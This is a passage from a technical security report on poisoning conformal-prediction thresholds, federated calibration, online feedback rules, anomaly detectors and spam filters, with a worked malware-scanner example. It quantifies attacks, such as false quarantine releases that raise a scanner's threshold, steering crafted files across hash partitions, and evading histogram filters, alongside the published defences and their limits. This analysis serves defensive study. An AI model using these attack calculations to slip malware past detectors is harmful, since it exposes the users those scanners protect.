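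A simple correction is to calibrate at a stricter target, $\alpha(1-\delta)$, for an assumed contamination level $\delta$. The second expression above then gives at most $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues show that no looser target works for every distribution. But the correction only bounds the false-alarm rate. It slightly helps an attacker who wants malware to pass, because it raises the threshold and a stricter target has a lower breakdown point.

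### Certificates that assume the worst

Certificates can also cover a poisoned calibration set by bounding what an attacker can achieve with a stated number of changes. The two 2024 certificates described here use scores that are higher for better-fitting labels. This report reverses the sign of those scores, so that a higher score always means a worse fit and a lower threshold always means smaller prediction sets.

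Zargarbashi and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter up to $k$ examples in the calibration set but cannot add or delete any. The attacker either changes labels or changes each example's features by a limited distance. The attacker aims to lower the threshold so that the method drops correct labels and coverage falls below the target.

The defender knows that the clean set is at most $k$ alterations away, but not which examples are false. The defence therefore uses the highest threshold that any set within that distance would produce. The clean threshold cannot be higher than this, so the prediction sets include every label they would have included without the attack. A standard solver finds the threshold in a few minutes. If the attacker altered features, the defender must first bound how far each score could have moved. Zargarbashi and colleagues do this by averaging the score over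 10,000 noisy copies of each input, because such an average can only change slowly as the input changes. The same bounds can protect against altered test inputs.

They tested false labels on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%.

| Labels flipped | Coverage under attack, ordinary threshold | Coverage under attack, certified threshold | Average labels per set, certified, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
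| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

The calibration sets had only 100 to 150 examples, so changing one or two labels mattered. Protecting against an attacker who can alter three calibration images keeps the prediction sets small, at an average of under 1.9 labels. If the attacker can alter every calibration image by a distance of up to 0.25, the average rises to 7.3 of the ten possible labels, and the output is nearly useless.

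The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker alters more than $k$ examples or moves an image further than assumed. It also doesn't cover append access, which an outsider is most likely to have. It protects only coverage, and Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may instead want to make the prediction sets larger.

That last limit is serious for a malware scanner. Suppose up to five of the 1,000 scores may be false and could originally have had any value. The highest threshold consistent with that is the 995th score instead of the 990th. An operator who uses it raises the threshold exactly as far as an attacker with five high-scoring files would have, and the miss rate rises from 4.7% to 7.7%. If eleven scores may be false, the certified threshold is infinite and the scanner flags nothing.

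An operator who worries more about missed malware can reverse the calculation and take the lowest plausible threshold. Guarding against eleven added files means moving the threshold down eleven positions. If the attacker did add eleven high scores, the threshold moves from the 1,001st score back to the 990th, which is the original clean threshold. If there was no attack, it falls to the 979th score, and the scanner blocks about 190 harmless files a day instead of 90. That increase seems acceptable if outsiders can add files to the calibration folder, but only if somebody has time to review the extra alarms.

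### Voting among separate calibration sets

Scholten and Günnemann, in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, assume a stronger attacker, who can add, delete and relabel examples. The attacker can also change an example's features by any amount, which counts as one deletion plus one addition. Their defence splits the calibration set into separate parts and computes a threshold for each. A label enters the final prediction set only if enough of these thresholds admit it.

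A hash of each example's content decides which part it goes into. For images, the hash can be as simple as the sum of the pixel values. Adding or deleting one example then affects only one part. If an ordered list were cut into equal pieces instead, a single insertion could shift examples across every boundary.

The number of votes a label needs comes from the binomial distribution. Each threshold admits the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the required number is set so that the correct label falls short with probability at most $\alpha$. With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label needs 18 votes, far more than a bare majority. A label with all 22 votes can therefore lose four and stay in the set, but a fifth poisoned example could remove it. A label with no votes stays out even if the attacker poisons 17 parts.

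Scholten and Günnemann used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for calibration. With four poisoned examples, they could guarantee for over 93% of test images that the attacker cannot remove any label from the prediction set. With fifteen, they could guarantee for over 87% that the attacker cannot add one. The prediction sets contained 0.94 labels on average (some were empty) and included the correct label 90.2% of the time, so this protection hardly enlarged the sets.

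These guarantees apply to individual inputs, which makes them stronger than a guarantee of average coverage. An attacker who targets one input cannot change its prediction set if that input is certified, but uncertified inputs have no such protection. The guarantees do not hold if the attacker poisons more examples than assumed.

Protecting the training data as well makes the prediction sets much larger. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training set and use their votes as the score. With the calibration data split into 40 parts, the average prediction set grew to 3.41 labels. Only about 31% of the sets were provably safe from losing a label when the attacker could poison three training examples and three calibration examples.

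Voting also needs more data as the error target gets stricter. Each part must keep at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples after the worst-case deletions, which is nine at a 10% target and 99 at 1%. The scanner's 1,000 files are therefore enough for ten parts of 100. By the binomial rule, a file passes if nine of the ten thresholds admit it. In a part this small the threshold is the highest score, so one crafted file can set it. An attacker who knows the hash can steer nine files into nine different parts and let any chosen malware through. Without voting, ten files would be enough, so at this target and sample size the defence gives no protection against an attacker who raises the threshold. It would need many more harmless files to help.

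A 2026 defence called EnCP, which Zhang and colleagues describe, also combines partitions with voting.

### When many clients supply the scores

Hospitals and banks sometimes train a shared model without pooling their data, an arrangement called federated learning. Each participant, or client, keeps its own calibration examples and sends the server only a summary of their scores. The server combines the summaries into one threshold for everyone. A malicious client can invent its scores, so it doesn't have to find odd-looking examples.

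*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) test the same three attacks. In a deflating attack, the attackers report the lowest possible scores. In an inflating attack, they report very high ones, and in a random attack, they add noise to the real scores. Kang and colleagues call the deflating attack a "coverage attack" and the inflating one an "efficiency attack", while Lari and colleagues use the two names the other way round.

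Both defences filter out suspicious clients before computing the threshold. The table shows coverage with and without the filter, for a 90% target. The ranges for Kang and colleagues span five datasets, including sleep recordings and pathology images, and the figures for Lari and colleagues come from synthetic data.

| Attack | Kang and colleagues, 40% malicious, no filter | With filter | Lari and colleagues, 20% malicious, no filter | With filter |
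|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflating | 80.5–83.7% | 89.7–90.3% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Inflating | 100% | 89.2–90.4% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Random | 93.7–100% | 90.0–92.8% | 91.7% | 90.0% |

The breakdown formula predicts the unfiltered results well. With a 10% error target and 20% of the scores at the bottom of the range, the error rate should be 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, which is exactly what Lari and colleagues measured. With 40%, it should be 16.7%, for a coverage of 83.3%. When either share of clients inflates its scores instead, the attack is well past the 10% breakdown point. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the method then returned every possible label for every input, so its output always included the correct label but was useless.

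#### Filtering by histogram

In the defence by Kang and colleagues, each client reports a histogram of its scores. The server measures the distance between every pair of histograms and gives each client a suspicion score equal to the average distance from its histogram to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is one less than the number of honest clients. The server discards the most suspicious clients and computes the threshold from the rest. If it doesn't know how many clients are malicious, it estimates the number by looking for the split that makes the honest histograms most alike.

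The method assumes that malicious clients are a minority and that the server already knows how many examples each client has. Otherwise a single client could claim a million examples and outweigh everyone else. It also needs honest clients to have similar score distributions. In the proven bound on coverage, one error term is

$$\frac{N_m\,\sigma}{n_b\,(1-\tau)},$$

where $N_m$ is the malicious clients' total number of examples, $n_b$ is the smallest number held by any honest client, $\tau$ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients, and $\sigma$ measures the largest difference between honest clients' expected histograms. With 40 malicious clients among 100 of equal size, the term is $120\sigma$. Even a $\sigma$ of 0.01 makes the bound meaningless. The filter did much better in practice than this suggests. When the researchers varied how much the clients' data differed, coverage under a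 deflating attack from 40% of them stayed between 88.7% and 91.3%.

#### What partial sharing adds

Lari and colleagues keep the histogram filter but base the suspicion score on the farthest neighbours instead of the nearest. To protect training, each client exchanges only $M$ of the model's $D$ parameters with the server in each round, chosen at random. If a malicious client adds random noise with variance $\sigma_B^2$ to each parameter it sends, this partial sharing reduces the expected squared size of the noise from $D\sigma_B^2$ to $M\sigma_B^2$. It also slows the arrival of honest updates, so it helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the delay.

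Training affects the threshold because the calibration scores are the trained model's errors. A better model makes smaller errors that are more alike across honest clients, which narrows the prediction intervals and should make false histograms easier to detect. The researchers tested this on a dataset of superconductors, predicting the temperature at which each material starts to superconduct. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious. The table gives the average width of the prediction intervals in kelvins.

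| Attack on calibration | Full sharing, no filter | Full sharing, filter | A quarter of parameters shared, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflating | 69.4 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Inflating | 365.0 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Random | 78.4 | 74.5 | 64.3 |

The filter protects the threshold with or without partial sharing. With the filter, coverage was 90.0% whether clients shared all the parameters or a quarter of them. Partial sharing made the intervals about 14% narrower but did not change coverage. When Lari and colleagues tested partial sharing without the filter, coverage was 87.6% under the deflating attack and 100% under the inflating one, about the same as with no defence.

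Partial sharing isn't the best protection for training either, unless the clients need to limit how much data they send. In the synthetic tests, taking the median of the clients' updates instead of the average gave intervals 0.44 wide, compared with 1.62 when clients shared a fifth of the parameters. Combining the two methods gave intervals 0.50 wide and cut the data sent by 80%. On a larger neural network that predicts the release year of songs, partial sharing narrowed the intervals from 28.9 to 27.6 years, which is well within the variation between runs.

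#### How an attacker could get past the filter

The theory behind the 2026 defence assumes the noise in training doesn't depend on which parameters a client is about to share. Lari and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker can see the selection and adapt to it. Their filtering guarantee also requires honest clients to have the same underlying error distribution, and malicious ones to send histograms that cluster far from it. Weak random noise is therefore harder to catch, though it also moves the threshold less. With coarse 25-bin histograms, the filter missed more than five of the 20 malicious clients in the random attack, and coverage rose only to 90.7%.

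A careful attacker could do more damage than random noise. To reach the breakdown point at a 10% error target, a fifth of the clients must each report half of their scores as very high, which makes their histograms conspicuous. At a 1% target, each has to falsify only 5% of its scores. The resulting histograms are much closer to honest ones than those produced by the attacks in these experiments, which all used a 10% target. A good result at 10% is therefore little evidence of how a federated malware scanner would perform at 1%.

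The server also has to set the histogram's range. Lari and colleagues set its upper end 10% above the largest error in a trial run. If a malicious client takes part in that run and reports an enormous error, nearly all honest scores fall into the lowest bin, and the filter can no longer distinguish the shapes of their distributions. Lari and colleagues suggest using a high quantile or a range based on the median instead.

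In the published algorithm, each client uploads a histogram for the filter and a separate summary of its scores for computing the threshold, and no step compares the two. A malicious client could therefore mount a simpler attack by sending an honest histogram with a false summary. Computing the threshold from the histograms themselves, as Kang and colleagues do, prevents this attack but loses some precision.

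## Attackers who can falsify the feedback that adjusts the threshold

Some systems adjust their threshold after every decision instead of computing it from a stored batch of scores. They raise it when someone reports a mistake and lower it slightly when a decision turns out to be right. An attacker who can file false reports can move such a threshold without having write access or altering a calibration set.

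### How the threshold follows the reports

The usual rule comes from online conformal prediction, the sequential counterpart of the split conformal method. An error is a decision that rejects the correct label, which for the malware scanner means a false alarm. With a step size $h$ and a target error rate $\alpha$, the threshold rises by $h(1-\alpha)$ after a reported error and falls by $h\alpha$ after a reported success. At a 10% target, one reported error raises the threshold as much as nine reported successes lower it.

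After $n$ decisions with $E$ reported errors, the threshold has changed by

$$h(1-\alpha)E - h\alpha(n-E) = h(E - \alpha n),$$

so the reported error rate is

$$\frac{E}{n} = \alpha + \frac{\text{total change in the threshold}}{hn}.$$

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and a maximum $B$. If the reports are true, the threshold cannot get far outside that range. When the threshold is above $B$, there are no errors, so every decision lowers it, and when it is below 0, every decision is an error and raises it. The total change therefore stays below about $B + h$, and the last term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. This works for any sequence of inputs, even one picked by an adversary, whereas split conformal prediction needs exchangeable data. But the rule keeps only the *reported* error rate at the target.

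### What false reports do in the long run

Let $m$ be the true error rate, and suppose an attacker gets a share $q$ of successes reported as errors. The reported rate is then $m + q(1-m)$. The threshold settles where this equals $\alpha$, which gives

$$m = \frac{\alpha - q}{1 - q}.$$

With a 10% target and $q$ at 5%, the true error rate settles at 5.3%. When $q$ is 10%, the false reports alone account for all the errors the rule allows. Any true errors then push the reported rate above the target, and the threshold climbs without limit.

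If the attacker instead hides a share $q$ of the errors, the reported rate is $m(1-q)$, and the true rate settles at

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{1-q}.$$

If an attacker hides half the errors, the true error rate doubles to 20%. Both formulas match those for a contaminated calibration set, so the breakdown points are the same.

| False reports | True error rate, 10% target | True error rate, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
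| None | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5% of successes reported as errors | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% of successes reported as errors | 5.3% | 0, threshold climbs without limit |
| Half of errors hidden | 20% | 2% |
| 5% of all reports reversed at random | 5.6% | 0, threshold climbs without limit |

Suppose the malware scanner adjusts its threshold this way, with a 1% target and a step size of 0.1, and receives correct feedback on each of the 9,000 harmless files it checks a day. Customers report a false alarm by releasing a file from quarantine. A malware author with a customer account can also release a harmful file that the scanner correctly blocked. The false report adds an error instead of replacing a success, but the first formula still applies if $q$ is the share of false reports among all reports.

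Each false report raises the threshold by 0.099, so 17 in quick succession move it from 2.33 to about 4.0, where the scanner misses half of all malware. Each harmless file that the scanner correctly allows lowers the threshold by only 0.001. It takes about 1,850 harmless files, or five hours, for the threshold to fall back to 2.5. To keep it at 4.0, the attacker must file about 91 false reports a day. Each report must be about a file that the scanner still blocks, so the attacker needs files that score above 4.

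The step size affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles. With a step of 0.01, the same jump takes 169 false reports instead of 17, but recovery takes about two days. A small step therefore reduces the effect of a sudden burst of false reports but makes the damage last longer.

As with a calibration set, lowering the threshold takes far more data than raising it. Submitting 9,000 dull files a day that all pass raises the false-positive rate for everyone else only to 2%.

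### Why one-sided corruption does the harm

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analyse the rule under any pattern of false reports. Let $F$ be the number of successes reported as errors and $H$ the number of errors reported as successes. Their proof contains an exact identity:

$$m = \alpha - \frac{F-H}{n} + \frac{\text{total change in the threshold}}{hn}.$$

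As long as the threshold stays within the range of the scores, the last term vanishes and the true error rate differs from its target by exactly $(F-H)/n$. False reports in opposite directions cancel out, so an attacker has the most effect by sending them all in one direction.

Reversing reports at random pushes the threshold up, as the table above shows, because successes are more common than errors. At a 10% target error rate, there are nine successes for every error, so random reversals initially create nine false errors for each real one they hide.

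From the identity, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the true error rate can stray from the target:

$$\frac{B+h}{hn} + \frac{|F-H|}{n} + \frac{\max\{\alpha H,\,(1-\alpha)F\}}{n}.$$

The first term is the error that exists even with honest feedback. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.01, it is about one percentage point after 10,000 decisions. The second term is the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. The third accounts for the fact that false reports can push the threshold outside the range of the scores, where honest feedback would have pulled it back.

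The bound is a worst case and is often loose. When an attacker turns 5% of successes into false errors at a 10% target, the true error rate falls by 4.7 points, while the bound's second and third terms add up to 9.0. If false errors made up 20% of all reports, the two terms would add up to 38 points, although a 10% error rate can fall by at most 10. The equilibrium formulas are more useful for judging a particular system.

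### Filtering and compensation

Wang and colleagues' first defence ignores reports that cannot be true. When the threshold is at or above $B$, the system accepts every label, so any reported error must be false, and the defence lowers the threshold anyway. When the threshold is below 0, the defence raises it regardless of the report. This removes the drift term from the bound and requires no knowledge of the attacker.

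If a malware scanner's scores are probabilities, the filter ignores false reports only once the threshold has reached 1, when the scanner already flags nothing. An attacker who holds the threshold at 0.99 never triggers the filter. Its main benefit is faster recovery, because the threshold can't climb to 5 during an attack and then take days to come down.

The second defence, active compensation, also measures how often the reports are false. On some decisions, the system deliberately sets the threshold to $B$ or 0, so it knows the correct report in advance and can compare it with the one it receives. It mixes the two settings to keep the average error rate on these probes at about the target. At a 10% target, for example, 45 of 50 probes accept everything and five reject everything.

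If each report is reversed independently with probability $p$, the system can correct for this on average. It treats a reported error as 1 and a reported success as 0, then replaces that number $\bar e$ with

$$\frac{\bar e - p}{1 - 2p}.$$

If each report is flipped with probability $p = 10\%$, a reported error counts as 1.125 and a reported success as −0.125. After a true error the average is $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$, and after a true success it is 0, so the threshold moves on average as it would with honest reports. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) had already corrected the updates for random label noise, but its method requires knowing the noise rate beforehand.

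To handle false reports that come in long runs, the system probes once at the start of each block of decisions and assumes that the feedback stays equally truthful or false until the next block. The guarantee depends on the share of decisions in a block for which that assumption fails. An attacker who knows the schedule can answer the probes truthfully and send false reports between them. Ten false reports in a block of 100 would loosen the guarantee by ten percentage points, as much as an entire 10% target. Probing at random times should make this harder, though an attacker may recognise a probe when the scanner suddenly lets blatant malware through.

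Probes also directly cause a scanner to miss harmful files. At a 1% target, 99 probes in 100 let everything pass. If the example scanner probed on one file in 100, it would pass about nine harmful files a day on top of the 47 it already misses.

### Which results cover an attacker

Wang and colleagues tested the defences in two experiments, neither of which included an attacker who chose which reports to falsify. In the first, a network classified 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with a 10% error target while independent random flips corrupted the reports. Without a defence, coverage rose close to 100% and the prediction sets grew towards all 100 labels. Filtering removed only part of the excess. Active compensation kept coverage close to 90% after 50 initial probes and did almost as well as a version given the true flip rate.

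The second experiment used 15,557 photographs from AVA, a collection rated for aesthetic quality, and the model had to predict each photograph's average rating. The feedback switched at random between periods of true and false reports. In the main test, a period lasted 200 decisions on average, and half of all reports were false in the long run. Compensation kept coverage near the target when probes were frequent. When they were less frequent, its estimate of the feedback's current state became outdated and coverage drifted upwards. The prediction intervals were narrowest at a medium probing rate, because frequent probes produce very wide intervals.

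The theory covers more than the tests do. The three-term bound and its counterpart for filtering hold for any sequence of false reports, including a strategic one. But the proof that compensation entirely removes the error in the long run assumes independent random flips. A separate guarantee allows adversarial flips, but it limits the damage only if the feedback rarely switches between true and false.

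According to *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), the ordinary split method usually keeps its coverage when calibration labels contain realistic random noise, but adversarial noise can make it lose coverage. Even coverage above the target is unsafe for a malware scanner, because the scanner then misses more malware.

The feedback in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) is incomplete but true, despite the word "adversarial" in the title. The system learns the correct label only when its prediction set contains that label.

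### False reports by people

Spammers have been manipulating user reports since at least 2010. That year Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. Microsoft alleged that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of Mizhen argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Mizhen was thought to have created the accounts that did this.

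In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers there used bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts, which kept the spammers' sending addresses usable for longer. The researchers' detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

The main account of false feedback at Gmail is *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Google's Elie Bursztein. It describes advanced spammer groups that regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein says they aimed to shift the boundary that the classifier learns, but doesn't say whether any of them worked. The same reports would also raise a threshold that followed user feedback, but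 Bursztein doesn't say that Gmail has such a threshold.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. In the example scanner, a limit of one report per account per day would force the attacker to use 91 accounts to hold the threshold at 4.0. That would stop an amateur, but 91 is small compared with the millions of accounts in Microsoft's complaint.

More recent cases mostly involve false complaints against legitimate content. Meta (2021) removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network linked to the Bolivian government that used fake accounts and mass reporting to get opposition figures suspended. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims*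 (2026) describes a campaign against groups that document the July 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. In February 2026, one group lost a Facebook page with about 547,000 followers. Another had two pages suspended almost immediately after eight to ten copyright strikes arrived at once.

These cases show that people can organise false reports on a large scale and that the reports can change a platform's decisions. They are weaker evidence that false reports can move a threshold, because a copyright strike counts against one page and so works more like a change to that page's score than to the rule for every page. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the false complaints made Meta's systems stricter or more lenient towards other pages.

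### Floods of false alarms

An attacker who cannot file reports can still give the operator a reason to raise the threshold. Suppose the attacker sends the example scanner 500 harmless files a day that all score 3.5. False alarms rise from 89 to 589 a day. If the operator responds by moving the threshold just above 3.5, the extra false alarms stop, but the scanner now passes 309 harmful files a day instead of 47. The attacker has in effect chosen the new threshold by choosing the decoys' score. The settings log would record an authorised change made for a sensible reason.

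Researchers have long known that attackers can create the alarms. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) studied decoy false alarms against Snort, an intrusion detector that compares network traffic with known attack patterns. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) list three uses for a flood of false alarms: exhausting the detector's computing resources, desensitising security staff and hiding real attacks among the alerts. A US government warning, reposted by LinuxSecurity, described a software package that could flood a detector with traffic from random internet addresses. Random addresses matter because an operator can block a flood from a single source without changing the threshold. Machine-learning filters are also vulnerable to a version of this attack. In experiments, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages.

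There is also evidence that false alarms change what operators do. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Analysts spend time reconfiguring tools and filtering noise to reduce false alarms. Most security teams also avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

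Alahmadi and colleagues give the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target as an example. Target's new detector flagged the malware, but staff at the company's Minneapolis security centre ignored the alarm. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off.

All of this concerns ordinary false alarms, not ones that an attacker caused. Most of the false alarms that interviewees described were correct detections of harmless activity, such as an outdated program that the company had decided to keep. Practitioners also disagree about how serious the problem is. In an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, they did not consider false alarms a significant issue.

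The number of decoys needed to provoke a response also depends on how many alerts the target already handles. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Five hundred decoys would barely change the workload there, so an attacker would need many more.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes parts of this route. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* now includes floods of minor actions that need human approval before an AI agent can proceed. *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers attacks that wear down confidence in a system until its owner does the work by hand. The complete attack is plausible, since there is good evidence for the flood and for the way staff react to false alarms in general, but none of the studies above documents an attacker who deliberately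 provoked an operator into raising a threshold.

Software can also adjust the threshold without an operator. The patent application *Limiting the output of alerts generated by an intrusion detection sensor* (Bardsley, Brock and colleagues, 2003) describes a detector that changes its own signatures and thresholds during a flood so that it sends fewer alerts, which protects the server that receives them. If these changes also make the detector less sensitive, an attacker can send a flood first, then attempt the real intrusion while the altered settings are in force.

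## Detectors and spam filters that retrain on live traffic

Retraining can change a classifier's decisions even when its threshold stays fixed, because it changes the scores. Network detectors and spam filters retrain often to keep up with new traffic, and outsiders supply much of that traffic. An attacker can therefore add training data just by sending requests or emails, which can be enough to shift the decision boundary.

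### Dragging a detector's average

One of the simplest network detectors represents requests as points, keeps the mean $c$ (the centroid) of recent traffic, and scores each new request by its distance from that mean. It flags requests that fall outside a threshold radius $r$ and uses the ones it accepts to update the mean. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much traffic an attacker needs to shift the accepted region until it includes a particular malicious request. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector's current state and can add requests, but can't alter or delete stored ones.

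In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector gives each new request a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of its memory. An accepted request $x$ then moves the mean by $(x-c)/n$. If $a$ is the direction from the mean to the malicious request, as a vector of length 1, the progress towards the target is

$$\frac{(x-c)\cdot a}{n}.$$

The detector ignores anything further than $r$ from the mean, so one request can contribute at most $r/n$. The attacker achieves this only with

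$$x = c + r\,a,$$

the point on the edge of the accepted region that faces the target. A request inside the edge moves the mean less, and a request elsewhere on the edge moves it partly sideways. The accepted region moves along with the mean, so the attacker can place the next request slightly further out. The detector accepts every one of these requests as normal.

The radius stays fixed throughout. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov note that operators usually tune it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that if a detector learned its radius from traffic, an attacker could poison the radius too. That would be a threshold attack in addition to the boundary shift.

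### What a shift of two radii costs

Let $D$ be the distance the mean has moved towards the target, measured in radii. If the detector never forgets anything, each new request counts for less than the one before. After $n$ initial requests and $i$ attack requests,

$$D \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that if a detector keeps all past requests, the number of attack requests needed rises exponentially with the distance. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes in traffic. With a fixed memory of $n$ requests, every attack request keeps its full weight, so $i$ attack requests produce a distance of $D = i/n$, and the number needed rises only linearly.

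Both formulas let the attacker supply all the traffic. If attack requests make up only a share $\nu$, harmless requests keep pulling the mean back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. After $i$ requests of both kinds, the expected shift is

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

The bracketed term approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the expected shift stays below $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends half the traffic can move the mean by less than one radius on average.

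This result assumes that the detector keeps learning from all harmless requests. In practice, some of them fall outside the accepted region as it moves. The detector then rejects them, they stop pulling the mean back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The expected shift is then at most

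$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

The table applies the formulas to a detector with $n = 1{,}000$ and an attacker who needs a shift of two radii.

| Detector | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory, 1,000 initial requests | At least 6,389 requests |
| Memory of 1,000 requests | 2,000 requests |
| Memory of 1,000, harmless traffic always accepted | More than two-thirds of all traffic |
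| Memory of 1,000, learning stops above 0.5% false positives | At least 66.5% of all traffic, according to the bound |

An attacker who sent three-quarters of the traffic would shift the mean by two radii after about 4,400 requests, 3,300 of them the attacker's own. The last row makes the attack look far easier than it is, because the rule would have stopped the learning long before that point. The model assumes that all harmless requests lie within one radius of the original mean. After a shift of two radii, the accepted region would touch that area at a single point, so the detector would flag practically all harmless traffic.

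Changing the rule for which old request to discard doesn't help much. One alternative is to replace the stored request most similar to the new one, which preserves the variety of the stored traffic. In simulations, the attack still progressed linearly against this rule, and it went faster the more dimensions the data had. With many dimensions, it was faster than against the simple version above.

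### Tests on web traffic

Real attacks needed much smaller shifts. Kloft and Laskov used web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, together with 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits. They represented each request by its three-byte sequences and set the radius to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The exploits typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region.

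At these distances, unlimited memory adds almost no protection. A shift of 0.18 radii takes about 197 requests with unlimited memory and 180 with a memory of 1,000, because the exponential curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. When the researchers attacked a detector that remembered 250 requests and replaced the one most similar to each new request, they had to overwrite at most 35% of its memory, or about 88 requests.

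When harmless traffic pulls the mean back, the attacker must by the formula supply at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. The researchers tested this by simulating one exploit, which had a predicted minimum of 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

Kloft and Laskov argue that reaching such a share would be impractical on a highly visible site, but a quiet site requires far fewer requests. The institute recorded 145,069 requests in ten days, so an attacker could reach 15.2% of the traffic by sending about 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds.

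The ideal attack point may not correspond to any valid request. The researchers approximated it by joining pieces of normal requests and placing them in a part of the message that web servers are supposed to ignore. This made the requests conspicuously long, and the attack moved at about half the theoretical speed of the simple version.

The suggested limit for the stopping rule is 0.5%, five times the normal false-positive rate. Another suggestion is to hold new traffic back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably. The estimate requires requests known to be harmless. The experiments had a set of these, but live traffic is unlabeled, so someone would have to keep such a set up to date.

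### Poisoning a spam filter with a dictionary

Spam filters can be attacked even when every training label is correct. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such an attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines the word scores into a score for the message. It then uses two thresholds to sort messages into legitimate, unsure and spam.

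The attack is a larger version of the causative availability attack described earlier, with a whole dictionary in the spam instead of a few ordinary words. Sending as many words as possible is the best strategy because adding a word never lowers another word's score. The attacker aims to block so much legitimate mail that people switch the filter off.

In a training set of about 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. At that rate, the spam filter from the start of the report would misclassify 3,240 of the 9,000 harmless messages it handles each day. Attack messages built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings.

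The attacker's messages made up 1% of the mail but a much larger share of the text. When they made up 2%, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training mail combined. Limiting how many words one message can contribute to training would weaken the attack considerably.

A focused attack needs far less text. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. In a test on 20 emails, 300 attack messages changed the filter's decision on 60% of the emails, even with only 30% of the words guessed correctly.

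#### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first measures each new message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training set. It trains small filters on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares their errors on 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if the average damage is too large. Each dictionary message reduced the small filters' correct decisions on legitimate mail by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. A cutoff between the two figures caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The defence did not catch the focused attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet and may have little effect on mail already in the collection.

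The second defence recalculates the two thresholds at each retraining. It trains the filter on half of the mail and picks thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail in the other half. If an attack raises all scores by the same amount, the thresholds rise with them and the decisions stay the same. In the test, the filter no longer put any legitimate mail in the spam folder, although it marked a moderate amount as unsure. But with only 1% attack messages in the training set, it also marked almost all spam as unsure. Users would have to sort through nearly all their spam by hand to find the legitimate mail marked unsure.

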